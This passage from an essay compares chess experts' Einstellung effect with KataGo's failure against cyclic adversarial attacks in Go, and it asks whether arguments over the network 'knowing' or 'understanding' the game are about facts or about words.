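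Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), tested whether the same thing happens to strong chess players. They used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One takes five moves and leads to a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which the king's own pieces block its escape. The other takes three moves and is less familiar. They asked players to think aloud while looking for the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move solution then saw an almost identical position, with a bishop on a different square so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second position.

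The chess rating scale that the researchers used has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points. The results were:

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when the familiar one also worked | Found it when the familiar one did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | More than 5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
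| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. In both cases, the distraction lowered the stronger players' performance by as much as three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent would normally score about 3% against them.

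Experts didn't expect so large an effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters found it.

All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then said they were looking for something quicker. Most gave up after about ten seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) describes a related experiment in which researchers recorded candidate masters' eye movements. These players believed they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

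KataGo's network similarly steers its search away from the moves that would save the ring. In both cases, the first judgement influences where the player looks for evidence against it. The similarity is rough, since nobody has shown that brains and tree searches go wrong for the same underlying reason.

In the chess experiment, moving the bishop removed the distraction but left the three-move mate in place, and every expert then found it, so they must have had the knowledge all along. But when Wu breaks a ring and KataGo judges the position correctly, he has removed the difficulty itself. This shows that the ring causes the error, but not that KataGo has a hidden ability to judge rings. A comparable Go experiment would leave the ring intact and remove whatever was distracting the network.

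The mistakes also have different consequences. The chess players who missed the shorter mate could still force checkmate, while KataGo loses the game. Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in more natural positions, where experts chose a familiar move over a better one, but the familiar move still gave them a clear advantage.

Skill also had opposite effects in the chess and Go results. Stronger chess players were less likely to miss the better solution, and the grandmasters never missed the three-move mate. In Go, a very weak early version of KataGo resisted the cyclic adversary better than the strongest one did, and the vision transformer became more vulnerable as it improved. The chess results show that experts can overlook things they know, but they are weak evidence that a grandmaster would ignore a threat to a large group for 100 moves.

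Human experts do depend on familiar positions in other ways. Dennett mentions a well-known finding that strong chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Like a network, they have adapted to the positions that normal play produces. But when they meet an unfamiliar position, they can work it out slowly from the rules.

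### Being told and being retrained

People can correct the mistake much more easily because they can fall back on a rule. Suppose you lose a ring to Pelrine, and a friend explains that he was capturing the whole ring from outside. The next time, you can count its liberties or capture the group inside before he finishes, whatever the size of the ring. No one seems to have tested this on players who had just fallen for the trick, but Tseng and colleagues also expect a human defence to carry over from one ring attack to the others.

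KataGo's developers, by contrast, had to add rings to its training games for months, and new adversaries still won with different ones.

Some of this difference has little to do with Go. KataGo has no input for advice, so nobody could tell it to count the ring's liberties. A person who had lost the ability to understand language could not follow that advice either, but might still play Go well. In Firestone's terms, KataGo's lack of language limits how it can receive information, and it would be unfair to treat that limit alone as ignorance of the game.

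Programmers can give a network some information directly. According to Halina, AlphaGo's input included the number of liberties next to its stones, so its network didn't have to count them, but it still had to learn what the numbers meant for the fight. A network also doesn't always use the information it receives. For example, KataGo disregarded the superko rule in the gift attack.

People don't always benefit from advice either. The chess experts knew to look for a shorter solution, but this didn't stop them from fixating on the familiar one. Bilalić and colleagues also found that experts who had already seen a position with both solutions took 78 seconds to find the short mate in a second position where it was the only solution. A similar group that saw only the second position took 37 seconds. A general warning that Pelrine has some trick might not help you much, because the advice has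 to direct you to the ring.

The more important difference is how many positions each correction applies to. One sentence of advice from a friend can correct your mistake because you already know how to count liberties and can apply the same idea to any group. You also spent a long time learning Go before you could use that advice, so comparing one sentence with months of training is misleading. But KataGo had trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, and it still had no single concept that one correction could fix in every position.

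### Disagreements about facts and about words

In his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that people can tell whether they disagree only about a word by no longer using it and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Something similar happened with *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Its author first wrote that the attack left Go "unsolved", and commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. The author agreed to change the title, and nobody had to change their mind about how KataGo would play.

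People who discuss Go programs online also disagree about the word "know". Some say that a network knows nothing and only contains numbers adjusted by training. Others reply that a strong program obviously knows whether a move kills a group. If both sides predict the same moves and activations, they disagree only about which states to call "knowledge".

Dennett's account relies the most on observation. Once we have chosen a set of games, we can measure how well the assumption of good play predicts KataGo's moves and how many exceptions it needs. Dennett would set aside the further question of whether KataGo really understands Go.

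The concept account is partly empirical. Researchers can test which groups a network judges correctly and whether some internal quantity tracks liberties and affects its moves, much as they have tested chess networks for look-ahead. But suppose two people agree that KataGo judges liberties correctly in more than 99.9% of games and fails on large rings. One says it has an incomplete concept of a liberty, and the other says it has a different concept that usually gives the same answer. More games won't settle this, though the two could also disagree about something testable, such as whether a small amount of training on rings would remove the error everywhere.

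If understanding requires a grasp of principles, the dispute is mostly about facts, because a learner that grasps a principle should be able to apply it to cases it hasn't practised. For example, researchers can train a program on small rings and test it on larger ones. But they have to choose how much variation to allow, because even chess grandmasters would fail Zhou and Riis's expert standard.

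Searle and Penrose disagree with their critics about what minds are and whether a computation could be one. That disagreement would remain even if everyone dropped the word "understanding", and no result in Go could settle it. Marcus's doubt about unfamiliar styles of play is easier to test, because anyone with a copy of KataGo can try such a style against it.
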